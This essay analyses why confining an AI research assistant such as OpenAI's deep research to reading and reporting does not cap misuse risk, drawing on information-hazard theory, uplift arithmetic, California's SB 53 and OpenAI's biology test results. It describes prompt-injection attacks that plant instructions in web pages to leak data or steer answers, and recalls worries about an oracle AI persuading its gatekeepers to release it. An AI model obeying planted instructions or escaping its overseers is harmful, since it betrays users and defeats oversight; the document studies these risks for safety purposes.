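# Why confining AI to information gathering does not bound misuse risk

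## What a research assistant does and what it cannot do

An AI research assistant searches sources over many steps, analyses what it finds and writes a report. It does not send messages, buy things or operate equipment. Google and OpenAI both offer one under the name deep research. OpenAI's version, which launched in February 2025, is the natural example because OpenAI published a long safety report on it.

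An AI system confined to information gathering can read and analyse but cannot change anything outside its own workspace. This makes it safer in some respects, since it cannot, for example, place a wrong order. It is less clear whether confinement also limits the harm a person can do with the system's help, because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, and the person who receives the report can act on it in ways the system cannot. How much the system adds to what that person could have done with other resources, such as an ordinary search engine, is called uplift.

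### Deep research at launch and since

At launch, a user of deep research typed a question, attached any relevant files, and did something else while waiting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the report arrived in the chat after 5 to 30 minutes, with citations to specific sentences or passages.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the fullest account of how a research assistant is built. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI started with an early version of o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempted browsing tasks, a second model graded each attempt against a known answer or a marking scheme, and training reinforced the behavior that earned good grades. The model learned to search, click,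 scroll, interpret files and combine information from many websites into one report.

It also learned to write and run Python programs for calculations and graphs. OpenAI ran this code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet connection. The code could calculate Sweden's share of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics, but only after the system had found the medal table by browsing. OpenAI rated the whole system medium risk before releasing it.

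In one of the launch examples, the model had to find an article from 2012 conference proceedings in the journal *Scientific Reports* that did not mention plasmons, and name the compound it studied. The model searched on guessed keywords, tried the journal's filters, ran into a page that would not open properly, and switched to searching for specific phrases. It then broadened the search to graphene and other materials, checking titles for mentions of plasmons as it went. A patient person with a browser could do all of this, but the model saves them the work. Experts who rated the system's work on difficult questions in their own fields judged that it had automated several hours of manual investigation, and OpenAI found that its success rate rose with the number of searches and other tool calls it could make.

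By late 2026 the product ran on OpenAI's latest models by default and gave the user more control. *Deep research in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, explains that the system proposes a research plan, which the user can edit, and that the user can interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. Besides the public web and uploaded files, deep research can now draw on connected apps, including document stores such as Google Drive and subscription services that hold industry data. It uses only the apps' read actions, not their write actions, so after nearly two years of upgrades it is still confined to gathering information.

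ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, goes beyond information gathering by combining deep research with a browser that can fill in forms and complete purchases. It must consult its user before taking actions that "affect the state of the world" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). That phrase is a rough test for the actions a confined assistant cannot take.

### Four stages of automation

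Engineers were sorting automated systems by what they do long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided a human operator's work into four stages and pointed out that a machine can take over each stage separately and to varying degrees. Air traffic control, one of the paper's main examples, illustrates the division well.

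| Stage | In air traffic control | With a research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar collects the positions of aircraft | The system searches, opens pages and reads files |
| Analysing it | A display projects where each aircraft is heading | The system compares sources, runs calculations and writes the report |
| Choosing a decision | The controller picks which aircraft to turn, perhaps from options that a program proposes | The reader chooses, perhaps from recommendations in the report |
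| Carrying it out | One keypress hands an aircraft to the next sector | The reader acts, or does not |

A research assistant does the first two stages in the table and some of the third. In another of OpenAI's launch examples, a user wanted to know where to market a translation app, and the report named first-tier and second-tier countries. This is a mild form of advice on a decision. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier devised a ten-level scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Suggesting options falls in the lower half of that scale. The fourth stage is left entirely to the reader.

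What dangers did the three authors have in mind? Mostly dangers to the operator's own performance. They judged a piece of automation first by its effect on mental workload, on the operator's awareness of the situation, on complacency and on skill, which fades when a machine does the work. After that came the reliability of the machine and the cost of a bad outcome. They put the risk of a decision as a product:

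risk = cost of an error × probability of that error

On this basis, they were fairly comfortable with highly automating the first two stages, provided the system was reliable, but were more cautious about automating decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

This is good advice for a control tower, but every item on the list concerns a system that fails an operator who wants it to work. If the operator means harm and the machine correctly gathers and analyses what the operator needs, no error has occurred. The probability term in the formula is then zero, and so is the risk it calculates. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote for designers of cockpits and control rooms, so this is not a mistake on their part, but applying their relaxed view of the first two stages to misuse requires a separate argument.

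Deep research can let down a well-meaning user. The software developer Simon Willison, who liked the product, observed in his note *Deep research System Card* (2025) that a reader can catch most invented facts by checking the references, but cannot easily tell when the searches have missed a crucial detail. A person who relies on such a report may be complacent in the sense that worried the engineers. Gaps in the report hinder a hostile user, however, so a more thorough report makes misuse easier.

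In the deep research system card, OpenAI reported as an improvement that deep research correctly answered 86 percent of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 55 percent for its older model o1. In the discussion of privacy, OpenAI warned that deep research makes it easier to assemble a person's addresses, phone numbers, activities and family ties from many websites, and that somebody could then misuse the result. The two passages do not contradict each other, because the test questions concerned publicly available facts and OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for things like a private person's home address. But both involve the same skill, so better training in finding facts about people raises the model's accuracy and, where refusals fail, also increases the privacy risk.

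### Why systems that act sit in the higher risk tiers

Most people who write about AI agents treat the later stages as the dangerous ones, and they have decent reasons. When a system carries out its own decisions, a mistake takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Some effects are hard to undo, such as a signed contract or an email to a customer. One wrong figure early on can also cause errors in many later steps. Agents work faster than their overseers can read, and a person who must approve hundreds of actions a day soon approves them without much thought. With a research assistant, there is always a pause before the output affects the world, which gives a careful reader a chance to catch mistakes.

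IMDA, Singapore's regulator for the digital sector, has turned much of this into guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two properties that people often conflate: action-space, the range of things an agent can do with its tools and permissions, and autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. In the framework, whether an agent can write as well as read is one factor in how severe a failure could be, on the ground that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot affect it.

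That is true of the database, but it doesn't cover what someone does after reading the answer. The Singapore scheme does not treat a read-only agent as automatically safe, because it counts access to sensitive data and exposure to outside systems as separate risks. But IMDA presents its list of harms (erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches, disruption to connected systems) as what happens when agents "malfunction", and the attackers in the document are mostly outsiders trying to subvert an agent. This focus is reasonable in advice to organisations that give agents to their own staff, but a public product used by millions of strangers is a different case.

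Other schemes grade agents by autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which ranks the agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these levels and applies stricter controls to the higher ones. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued similar advice in joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed's summary, the guidance's core recommendation is to begin with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding autonomy.

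A research assistant can rank high on an autonomy scale even though its tools give it little power to change anything. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels of their scale with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the top level, the agent searches, downloads data, writes code and delivers a finished report with no user involvement, which is close to what deep research did at launch. OpenAI later let users edit the plan and interrupt the work, so the current product is arguably less autonomous than the 2025 one, but that is no reason to think it has become less useful to somebody with a bad purpose.

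Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that needs a single approval from its user, and conclude that the two carry similar risks if the user will simply approve. Human oversight therefore restrains a system only to the extent that the person overseeing it is willing to restrain it.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) contains a scale of laboratory autonomy. At the lowest level, called advisory, the system proposes information or procedures, and a human selects and executes every action. The next level adds software, databases and code, but no physical equipment, and deep research would sit at about this level. The scale is meant to keep people from confusing chat systems with robotic laboratories, and it does that well. Using it to rank misuse risk would require the further assumption that the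 human at the bench is either harmless or unable to follow the procedure.

### What reading sends out

Even a research assistant that only reads web pages has some outside effects, because it must request each page from a server, and the request itself carries information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. A web address may include extra text at the end. If that text contains a user's private data, the assistant has in effect sent the data to whoever runs the site, who can read it in the log.

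An attacker could try to cause a leak by prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page in the hope that a model reading the page will follow them. OpenAI's example was a user who asks about some code and has left an access key in the conversation. OpenAI barred deep research from constructing web addresses or navigating to arbitrary ones, so that even a model following planted instructions could not put the key into an address. It also trained the model to resist such instructions. In tests with planted text, five kinds of attack had succeeded between 1.5 and 4 percent of the time before these measures, and afterwards none succeeded more than about 0.5 percent of the time. With images, the rates fell from between 5 and 19 percent to under 3 percent, on only a few dozen trials each. These attacks tried to change the final answer, for instance by making the model recommend a particular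 website, so the published figures do not measure leaks directly.

The rule has since become more flexible. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check called Safe Url, which covers searches and page visits in deep research and other products. When a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, the check either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Both the earlier rule and this check protect the user from threats in strangers' web pages, so neither hinders a user who wants the report for a harmful purpose.

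## How harm can pass through the person who reads the answer

The argument that confinement does not limit misuse rests on the fact that the reader of a report can act on it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lack of knowledge holds back some serious harms. Some people who would like to cause them fail, or never start, because they do not know how.
2. A research assistant can supply some of the missing knowledge.
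3. A person can carry out the physical steps that the assistant cannot.
4. So removing the system's ability to act does not cap the harm that people can do with its help.

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) points out that a burglar is more likely to succeed if he knows where the money is and when the owner will be home. He can get this information from someone who has never been near the house. If he gets it from a read-only AI system instead, the system's inability to break in does not make the owner any safer.

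All three premises have to hold for the same harm. Anybody knows how to throw a brick, so an assistant that explains it adds nothing, and premise 1 fails. Some projects need a national laboratory, so hardly any reader could act on even a perfect report about them, and premise 3 fails for nearly everyone. The argument applies to the harms between these extremes.

The conclusion implies only that nobody can use a list of the things a system cannot do to work out an upper limit on the harm it could cause. It does not imply that the assistants on sale today cause much harm, or that a confined system is as dangerous as one that acts. The actual amount of harm depends heavily on premise 2, which is an empirical claim.

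### Information that enables harm

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The second half covers a research assistant, because someone else can decide to use its answers to cause harm. Bostrom excluded orders, such as a dictator's command to invade a country, where the words themselves set the harm in motion. That exclusion doesn't apply to a report, because its reader chooses what to do with the information.

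The definition is also limited to true information. Falsehoods can do harm too, but Bostrom left them aside because many of the ways they do so are obvious. This limit is another reason the hazard grows as a research assistant improves.

Three of Bostrom's categories closely fit the work of a research assistant. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person can work those out. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, as with the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already known. An assistant can create a data hazard by retrieving a document, an idea hazard by explaining a principle, and an attention hazard by ranking a list of options, which is much of what people want from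 a good research report.

Bostrom also distinguished two ways an information system can be dangerous. It can malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, or it can work as its designers intended and serve a harmful purpose. His example of the second was a government database about citizens. A privacy advocate may fear that hackers will break into it, but may also fear that it will work as intended and that a later, worse government will inherit it. The error-based formula of Parasuraman and colleagues leaves out this second kind of danger.

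Biologists already treat information as a separate source of risk. *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 article on a survey of life scientists, follows World Health Organization guidance in distinguishing it from biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety concerns accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory, and biosecurity concerns people who deliberately misuse biological material. Dual-use information risks arise when researchers publish or share findings that make it easier for others to do harm. A laboratory with perfect containment and an honest staff can still create an information risk by publishing its findings.

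These hazards do not by themselves justify withholding information that sounds dangerous. Bostrom catalogued them without trying to establish how common or serious they are. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom found rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

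### Oracles, tools and the Scientist AI

Writers on AI safety discussed systems that only answer questions long before such systems were sold, but most of them were worried about something other than misuse. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied what they called an oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They were concerned that a superintelligent machine might have flawed goals, and they concluded that controlling even this limited kind would be a considerable challenge. A year earlier, Bostrom had described a similar fear that a superintelligence able to communicate only by text might talk its human gatekeepers into letting it out. In a case of misuse, the user is the one with bad intentions rather than the one being deceived, and the machine may have no bad intentions.

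An email exchange between Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn came closer to the misuse problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky proposed a system that would predict the results of possible actions and display them on a screen, much as Google Maps gives directions but does not drive the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because somebody could connect it to a trivial program that repeatedly asked it what to do and carried out the answers.

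Karnofsky accepted that his system would be "enormously dangerous", but for a simpler reason: "it would help its user get whatever that user wanted". He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about Tallinn's trivial program. Tallinn agreed that someone might try this, but thought an ambiguous question could easily wreck both the plan and the world. Both men were imagining a machine far more capable than deep research, so the danger they described does not apply to deep research at the same scale, but harm can still pass through a user who reads the output and acts on it.

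A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the idea into a general distinction between tools and agents. He described both as programs that first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with the likely intermediate results and the alternatives, and leaves the user to decide.

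However, a user with a harmful aim can read the recommended action and carry it out. The user then supplies the second step and completes the program that Karnofsky called an agent. His essay touches on this possibility only in a parenthesis, in the remark that "tools (while dangerous) are much safer than agents". That was fair enough for his purpose, because he was comparing tools with superintelligent agents that might pursue a badly specified goal on their own, and a tool with no goal of its own avoids that danger.

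Some of Karnofsky's critics objected that a tool would have to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed, or collect more through a small set of safe, pre-approved actions, such as queries to a Google service. It could ask for anything beyond that, and its operators could give it more freedom as they gained experience. This is close to a description of deep research. Karnofsky offered these limits in response to a worry about what the tool might do while collecting data, and they don't restrict what the user does afterwards. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later reply to the proposal, Gwern lists several problems, including that even a safe oracle or tool that stays in its box can be misused.

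*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed recent proposal of this type. It divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence without the other two. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would keep no memory between questions, and its training would not reward it for changing anything in the world.

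The Scientist AI is designed to have no agency, which makes it a stricter design than deep research, which OpenAI trained to complete tasks. Bengio and colleagues still write that, although the design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, "further measures are needed to prevent misuse". They describe how a bad actor could ask the system how to achieve some goal, such as building a new weapon, then follow the answer, report what happened and ask again. Repeated often enough, this makes the system and its user together an agent.

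The further measures are technical guardrails, security around access to the system, and law. As a technical guardrail, another copy of the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an answer would lead to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if that probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues propose the same kind of check for AI agents that act in the world. The protection against misuse therefore comes from checking the content of the answers, and a system needs that check whether or not it can act.

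### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Premise 2 holds only if the assistant provides some uplift. To put a number on it, let p₀ be a person's chance of completing a task with other resources, such as the internet, and let p₁ be the same person's chance with the AI as well. There are two natural ways to compare them:

uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀

uplift as a ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Relative and absolute increases in the chance of success can rank the same cases in opposite orders. Suppose a novice, meaning someone with little or no training in the field, goes from a 0.1 percent chance of success to 1 percent, while an expert goes from 50 percent to 75 percent. The novice's chance has grown tenfold and the expert's by only half, but the novice has gained 0.9 percentage points and the expert 25. If the two were equally likely to try, the expert's increase would be more worrying.

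The difference matters more than the ratio for expected harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero and can be enormous when the baseline is tiny, but an analyst can sometimes estimate it without knowing how hard the physical part of the task is.

Neither measure counts the people who try only because the assistant exists. If an assistant quadruples the chance of success per attempt and doubles the number of attempts, expected successes rise eightfold. A test that gives volunteers a task and compares their scores would detect only the fourfold increase in the chance of success.

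### A chain of four steps

Sandberg and Nelson modelled biological risk in 2020 as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The example below uses the same idea with invented numbers and no particular harm in mind. A person has to find the relevant information, turn it into a workable plan, obtain the materials and do the physical work. Each step has a 0.3 chance of success, and the steps are independent, so the chance that all four succeed is

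0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81 percent.

Now a research assistant raises the chance of each knowledge step to 0.6 and leaves the physical steps alone:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0324, or 3.24 percent.

The person's chance is four times as high, although the system has not touched anything outside its workspace. A perfect assistant, which made both knowledge steps certain, could raise the chance to at most 9 percent, which is the chance of completing both physical steps (0.3 × 0.3).

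This ceiling belongs to the user and the user's circumstances. A more skilled person with better access to materials, who has a 0.8 chance at each physical step, can use the same assistant and get very different results:

| User | Chance at each knowledge step | Chance of completing all four steps | Ratio to baseline | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical steps at 0.3 | 0.3 (baseline) | 0.81% | 1 | 0 |
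| Physical steps at 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.24% | 4 | 2.43 |
| Physical steps at 0.3 | 1 | 9% | 11.1 | 8.19 |
| Physical steps at 0.8 | 0.3 (baseline) | 5.76% | 1 | 0 |
| Physical steps at 0.8 | 0.6 | 23.04% | 4 | 17.28 |
| Physical steps at 0.8 | 1 | 64% | 11.1 | 58.24 |

The ratios are the same for both users because the physical steps cancel out when one chance is divided by the other, but the gain in percentage points is about seven times as large for the skilled user. A developer who knew everything about the assistant, including which actions it could not take, would still not know whether the ceiling was 9 percent or 64 percent.

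The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is seldom true of real tasks. People who do well at one step tend to do well at the others. In an extreme case, 30 people out of 100 would succeed at all four steps and the other 70 would fail at all four. Each step would still have a 30 percent success rate, but so would the whole chain, and perfect knowledge would not raise it because the 70 would still fail at the physical work. The skills could also be split between people. If 30 people can do the physical work but lack the knowledge, and a different 30 have the knowledge but can't do the physical work, nobody succeeds without help. An assistant that supplied all the missing knowledge would then raise the success rate from zero to 30 percent.

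Advice can also improve the physical work. Someone whose first attempt fails may ask why, and a good answer makes the second attempt more likely to succeed. If a perfect assistant also raised the chance of success at each physical step from 0.3 to 0.4, the ceiling on overall success would rise from 9 percent to 16 percent. Separating knowledge steps from physical steps therefore probably understates how useful the assistant would be to a persistent user.

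Even without AI, persistence raises the chance of success. With three independent tries at each step, a 0.3 chance becomes about 0.66, and the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.81 percent to about 19 percent. An assistant that returns a report in half an hour lets the user retry the knowledge steps quickly. Retrying the physical steps still takes time and money, and may attract attention.

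### If the information is already public

A common objection to premise 2 is that a research assistant mostly finds what is already on the internet, and that it adds nothing if anyone could have looked up the same information.

An assistant that supplies public information sometimes provides no uplift, because the person would have found and understood the same material without it. In that case p₁ equals p₀. But even when information is public, a particular person may not have found it, recognised its importance and put it together with the rest without help. Public availability raises the baseline p₀, but it closes the gap with p₁ completely only in the limiting case.

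Bostrom answered the objection in his account of attention hazards. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search through a great many to find one likely to work. Someone who points to a few especially potent ones shortens that search, even if all of them are already published. An assistant that saves hours of manual searching shortens it further. Its report can also contain a conclusion that appears in none of the sources. Developers and outside experts have tried to measure how much retrieval adds in dangerous fields by testing it.

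California's Senate Bill 53 contains a version of the objection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, described it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. The law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines much of what they must assess.

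The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
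- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

For weapons, the definition requires only assistance, which a model can give just by providing information. This supports the argument that confining a model to information gathering does not bound misuse risk. For cyberattacks, the definition requires the model itself to act without supervision. That clause would not cover a person who read an assistant's report and then carried out the attack alone, even though the knowledge could pass through a reader in the same way.

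The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A California Legislature analysis lists this exclusion among amendments to the bill that also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

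The exclusion is sensible for a model that repeats a page from a textbook. It also usefully prevents a developer from citing a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was public. But it is harder to apply to a research assistant's report. Suppose a report combines public facts from 60 web pages into an explanation that nobody has published before. The words "substantially similar form" suggest that the exclusion would not cover the explanation, but a developer could argue that the information was accessible all along, page by page. The law's list of definitions does not include the phrase, so it does not settle the question.

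A second difficulty is that the exclusion depends on whether information is accessible and ignores how much effort it takes to find. A document that would take a novice a month to find is as accessible, in the ordinary sense, as the first search result. An assistant that finds it in ten minutes may provide considerable uplift with information that the law disregards.

### If skill and materials are the real barrier

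Another objection is that although an assistant can supply knowledge, a lack of knowledge is not what holds people back. Much practical work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. It also depends on equipment and supplies that sellers may refuse to sell to some buyers.

People have had this dispute about biology before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, treats it as a myth that amateur biologists could offer bioterrorists knowledge, tools and equipment. It quotes bold predictions, including one from a 2008 article in which people of average intelligence create new organisms in their garages. This history is a reason to be cautious about predicting that a well-written report will turn a novice into an expert.

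In terms of the four-step chain, the objection is that the product of the physical steps is small. If it is close to zero for everyone who means harm, the assistant's contribution is also close to zero, however good its reports are. But that contribution would be small because the work is difficult and materials are controlled, and it would stay small only as long as both remained true. Confining the assistant to information gathering would not be what kept it small, so the objection does not refute the argument's conclusion.

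The physical steps are also much harder for some people than for others. A trained professional with a grudge may already have the skills and equipment, and lack only one piece of specialist knowledge from outside their field. The difficulty can also change over time. Jonathan Tucker, a weapons expert quoted in the 2014 paper, expected the reagents and tools of synthetic biology to become available eventually in commercial kits. How well written advice can substitute for tacit knowledge might also change, and researchers have begun to test this in laboratories.

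Some harms need almost no skill or materials. OpenAI's privacy warning about deep research concerned one such harm. For a stalker, finding the person is the hard part, and getting to them may take only a bus ride. The objection carries weight for elaborate technical projects but very little for a case like this.

### What confinement does prevent

Confining an AI to information gathering removes some harms entirely, such as an agent's own mistaken orders and misdirected emails. Two of the three kinds of incident in the California law, unsupervised criminal conduct and escape from control, also become less likely when a system can take few actions.

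Confinement can reduce misuse somewhat. Suppose an agent with the same knowledge as the assistant in the invented chain could also place orders, and this raised the user's chance of obtaining the materials from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance of completing the chain would rise from 3.24 percent to 6.48 percent. Confining the system would halve the risk but still leave it at four times the baseline. Confinement also leaves the work to the user, who can do only a limited amount in a day, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

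These are good reasons to prefer a confined system where it will do the job, and they are compatible with the argument that harm from the system's own actions is separate from harm from the user's actions. Confinement can bring the first kind of harm close to zero while the second rises with the quality of the reports.

Even the first quantity stays low only while nobody connects the system to one that can act. In 2011 Tallinn had to imagine a program that would act on an oracle's answers. Today a user can paste a research assistant's report into an agent that fills in forms and completes purchases. The person in premise 3 can then give the agent some of the remaining steps, and the limits on the research assistant don't restrict the agent.

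## How OpenAI tested and rated deep research

Before extending deep research beyond its Pro subscribers, OpenAI gathered a good deal of evidence on what knowledge the system could supply, and it published the results in the system card on February 25, 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced the one OpenAI tested, so the scores are out of date. How OpenAI turned the scores into ratings is still useful to study, because it had to judge the misuse risk of a product that could only read and report.

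### The four levels and the release rule

The ratings came from a rulebook that OpenAI had written fourteen months earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to complete long tasks and acquire resources by itself. "Catastrophic" meant hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. In each category a model could rate Low, Medium, High or Critical. For weapons and cyberattacks, the levels ran roughly as follows:

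| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model's information is about as useful as a textbook or search engine | The model helps only with non-programming work, such as translation |
| Medium | The model gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | The model saves skilled operators a lot of time, for example by more than doubling their speed |
| High | The model gives such help to anyone with basic training, or enables an expert to develop a new threat | The model develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets by itself, or carries out a detailed attack plan by itself |
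| Critical | The model enables anyone to create a known threat, or an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or it can run the whole process through connected equipment | The model can attack software of every kind by itself, or devise and execute new attacks from a broad goal |

A Low rating in the weapons column means the model gives no more help than a textbook or search engine. Higher ratings depend on how much the model helps a person, and only one of the three routes to Critical requires the model to control equipment, so a system confined to information gathering could reach any level in that column. In the cyber column, High is the first level whose definition describes what a model does without a human. California's law later made much the same distinction between assistance with weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks.

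OpenAI reasonably called these thresholds speculative, since nobody had much experience measuring such things in 2023. But it used them to set strict limits. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below after mitigation, meaning with safeguards in place, and could not continue developing a model that still rated Critical after mitigation.

OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four categories on the scorecard it published with the system card. Medium was the highest level at which the rule permitted release, so a High rating in any category would have blocked the product. OpenAI's staff had worked out in advance which results would indicate which level, but the scores alone did not determine the ratings. When a model reached or approached one of these indicators, an internal Safety Advisory Group looked more closely and decided the level, so OpenAI was rating a product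 it wanted to sell.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this rule with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allowed it to release a model with High capability if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under the new version and rated it High for biology and chemistry that July. The new version also cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first models OpenAI released under the new version, o3 and o4-mini, were below High in all three.

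### What the tests compared

OpenAI tested two versions of deep research. The pre-mitigation model was a research version without the safety training of the released product, and the post-mitigation model was the product itself. Comparing them roughly shows how much ability the safeguards keep from an ordinary user. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions also differed in other training they received after their initial training.

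OpenAI also ran many of the tests both with and without browsing. The difference in scores shows what searching the web adds to what the model already knows. This is the more interesting comparison for a research assistant, since searching distinguishes it from an ordinary chatbot.

OpenAI gave questions to models and compared their scores with those of other models or human experts. Neither comparison measures how much uplift a model gives a person. In the system card, "uplift" usually means that one model outscored another or that browsing raised a score. A model that correctly answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions might greatly improve a novice's chances, or not improve them at all if the novice can't do the laboratory work.

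OpenAI warned that its scores were a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might improve its performance. That is a good reason to read a low score cautiously. But the scores don't set a lower bound on harm, which also depends on equipment, materials and physical skill that a written test leaves out.

### Biology

OpenAI concluded that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which fitted its definition of Medium. It also said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. That capability would have meant a High rating, and OpenAI expected its models to reach it in the near future.

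Three of the tests behind this conclusion compared deep research with people:

| Test | Deep research | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | 62% before mitigation, 55% after, both with browsing | Above the human average |
| ProtocolQA, 108 short-answer questions about faulty laboratory protocols | 28% with browsing, 27% without, both after mitigation | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |
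| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 68% and 72% | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |

The system card is unclear about which tacit-knowledge score used browsing. It gives the scores "with and without browsing" as 68 and 72 percent, which in that order would mean browsing lowered the score. But the same passage reports a 4-point gain from browsing, which requires the opposite order.

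The format of the questions seems to have mattered a great deal. Deep research beat most of the individual experts when it could choose from a list of answers, but it scored 14 points below the median expert on ProtocolQA, where it had to write its own. ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI removed the options to make it harder and more realistic. To set the human baseline, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. A person whose experiment has just failed does not get a list of possible explanations, so the ProtocolQA result is probably the better guide to how much practical help deep research could give in early 2025.

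Small differences on tests of this size mean little. One percentage point on ProtocolQA is about one question. If the 108 questions are treated as a random sample from all the questions OpenAI might have asked, the usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 108) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points either way.

OpenAI calculated its published intervals differently, by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each question while keeping the questions fixed. It acknowledged that this can make the intervals too narrow for small tests. So the gap between ProtocolQA scores with and without browsing is indistinguishable from noise, though the gap between the model and the median expert is harder to attribute to noise.

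The tacit-knowledge test bears on the objection that practical skill is the real barrier to misuse. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, using questions meant to be obscure to anyone who had not worked in the field or tried the procedures. A model with no laboratory experience answered around 70 percent of them correctly, so at least some of what specialists regard as tacit knowledge must be written down somewhere or inferable from written sources. The test could not measure dexterity or the judgment to notice when something looks wrong at the bench.

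Two other public tests gave similar results. On BioLP-Bench, which covers laboratory protocols, deep research beat an expert baseline of 38.4 percent. On 1,520 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, it scored 90 percent with browsing, compared with 86 percent for the older models o1 and o3-mini. Because recent models all score nearly the same on this second test, it is not much use for telling them apart.

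#### What the safeguards changed

The safeguards had their largest effect on a set of long-form questions about sensitive steps in creating a biological threat. The pre-mitigation model, working without browsing, scored above 20 percent in every category. The released model refused, and scored 0 percent on all the physical steps. The 20 percent figure was only a lower bound, and OpenAI thought the test was close to becoming too easy to be informative.

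On the virology questions, by contrast, the safeguards lowered the score only from 62 to 55 percent, probably because many troubleshooting questions look like ordinary laboratory work. A model trained to refuse openly dangerous requests will still answer these questions, and it must do so to be useful to biologists. Such an answer may be harmful only because of the user's purpose, which the model usually cannot determine.

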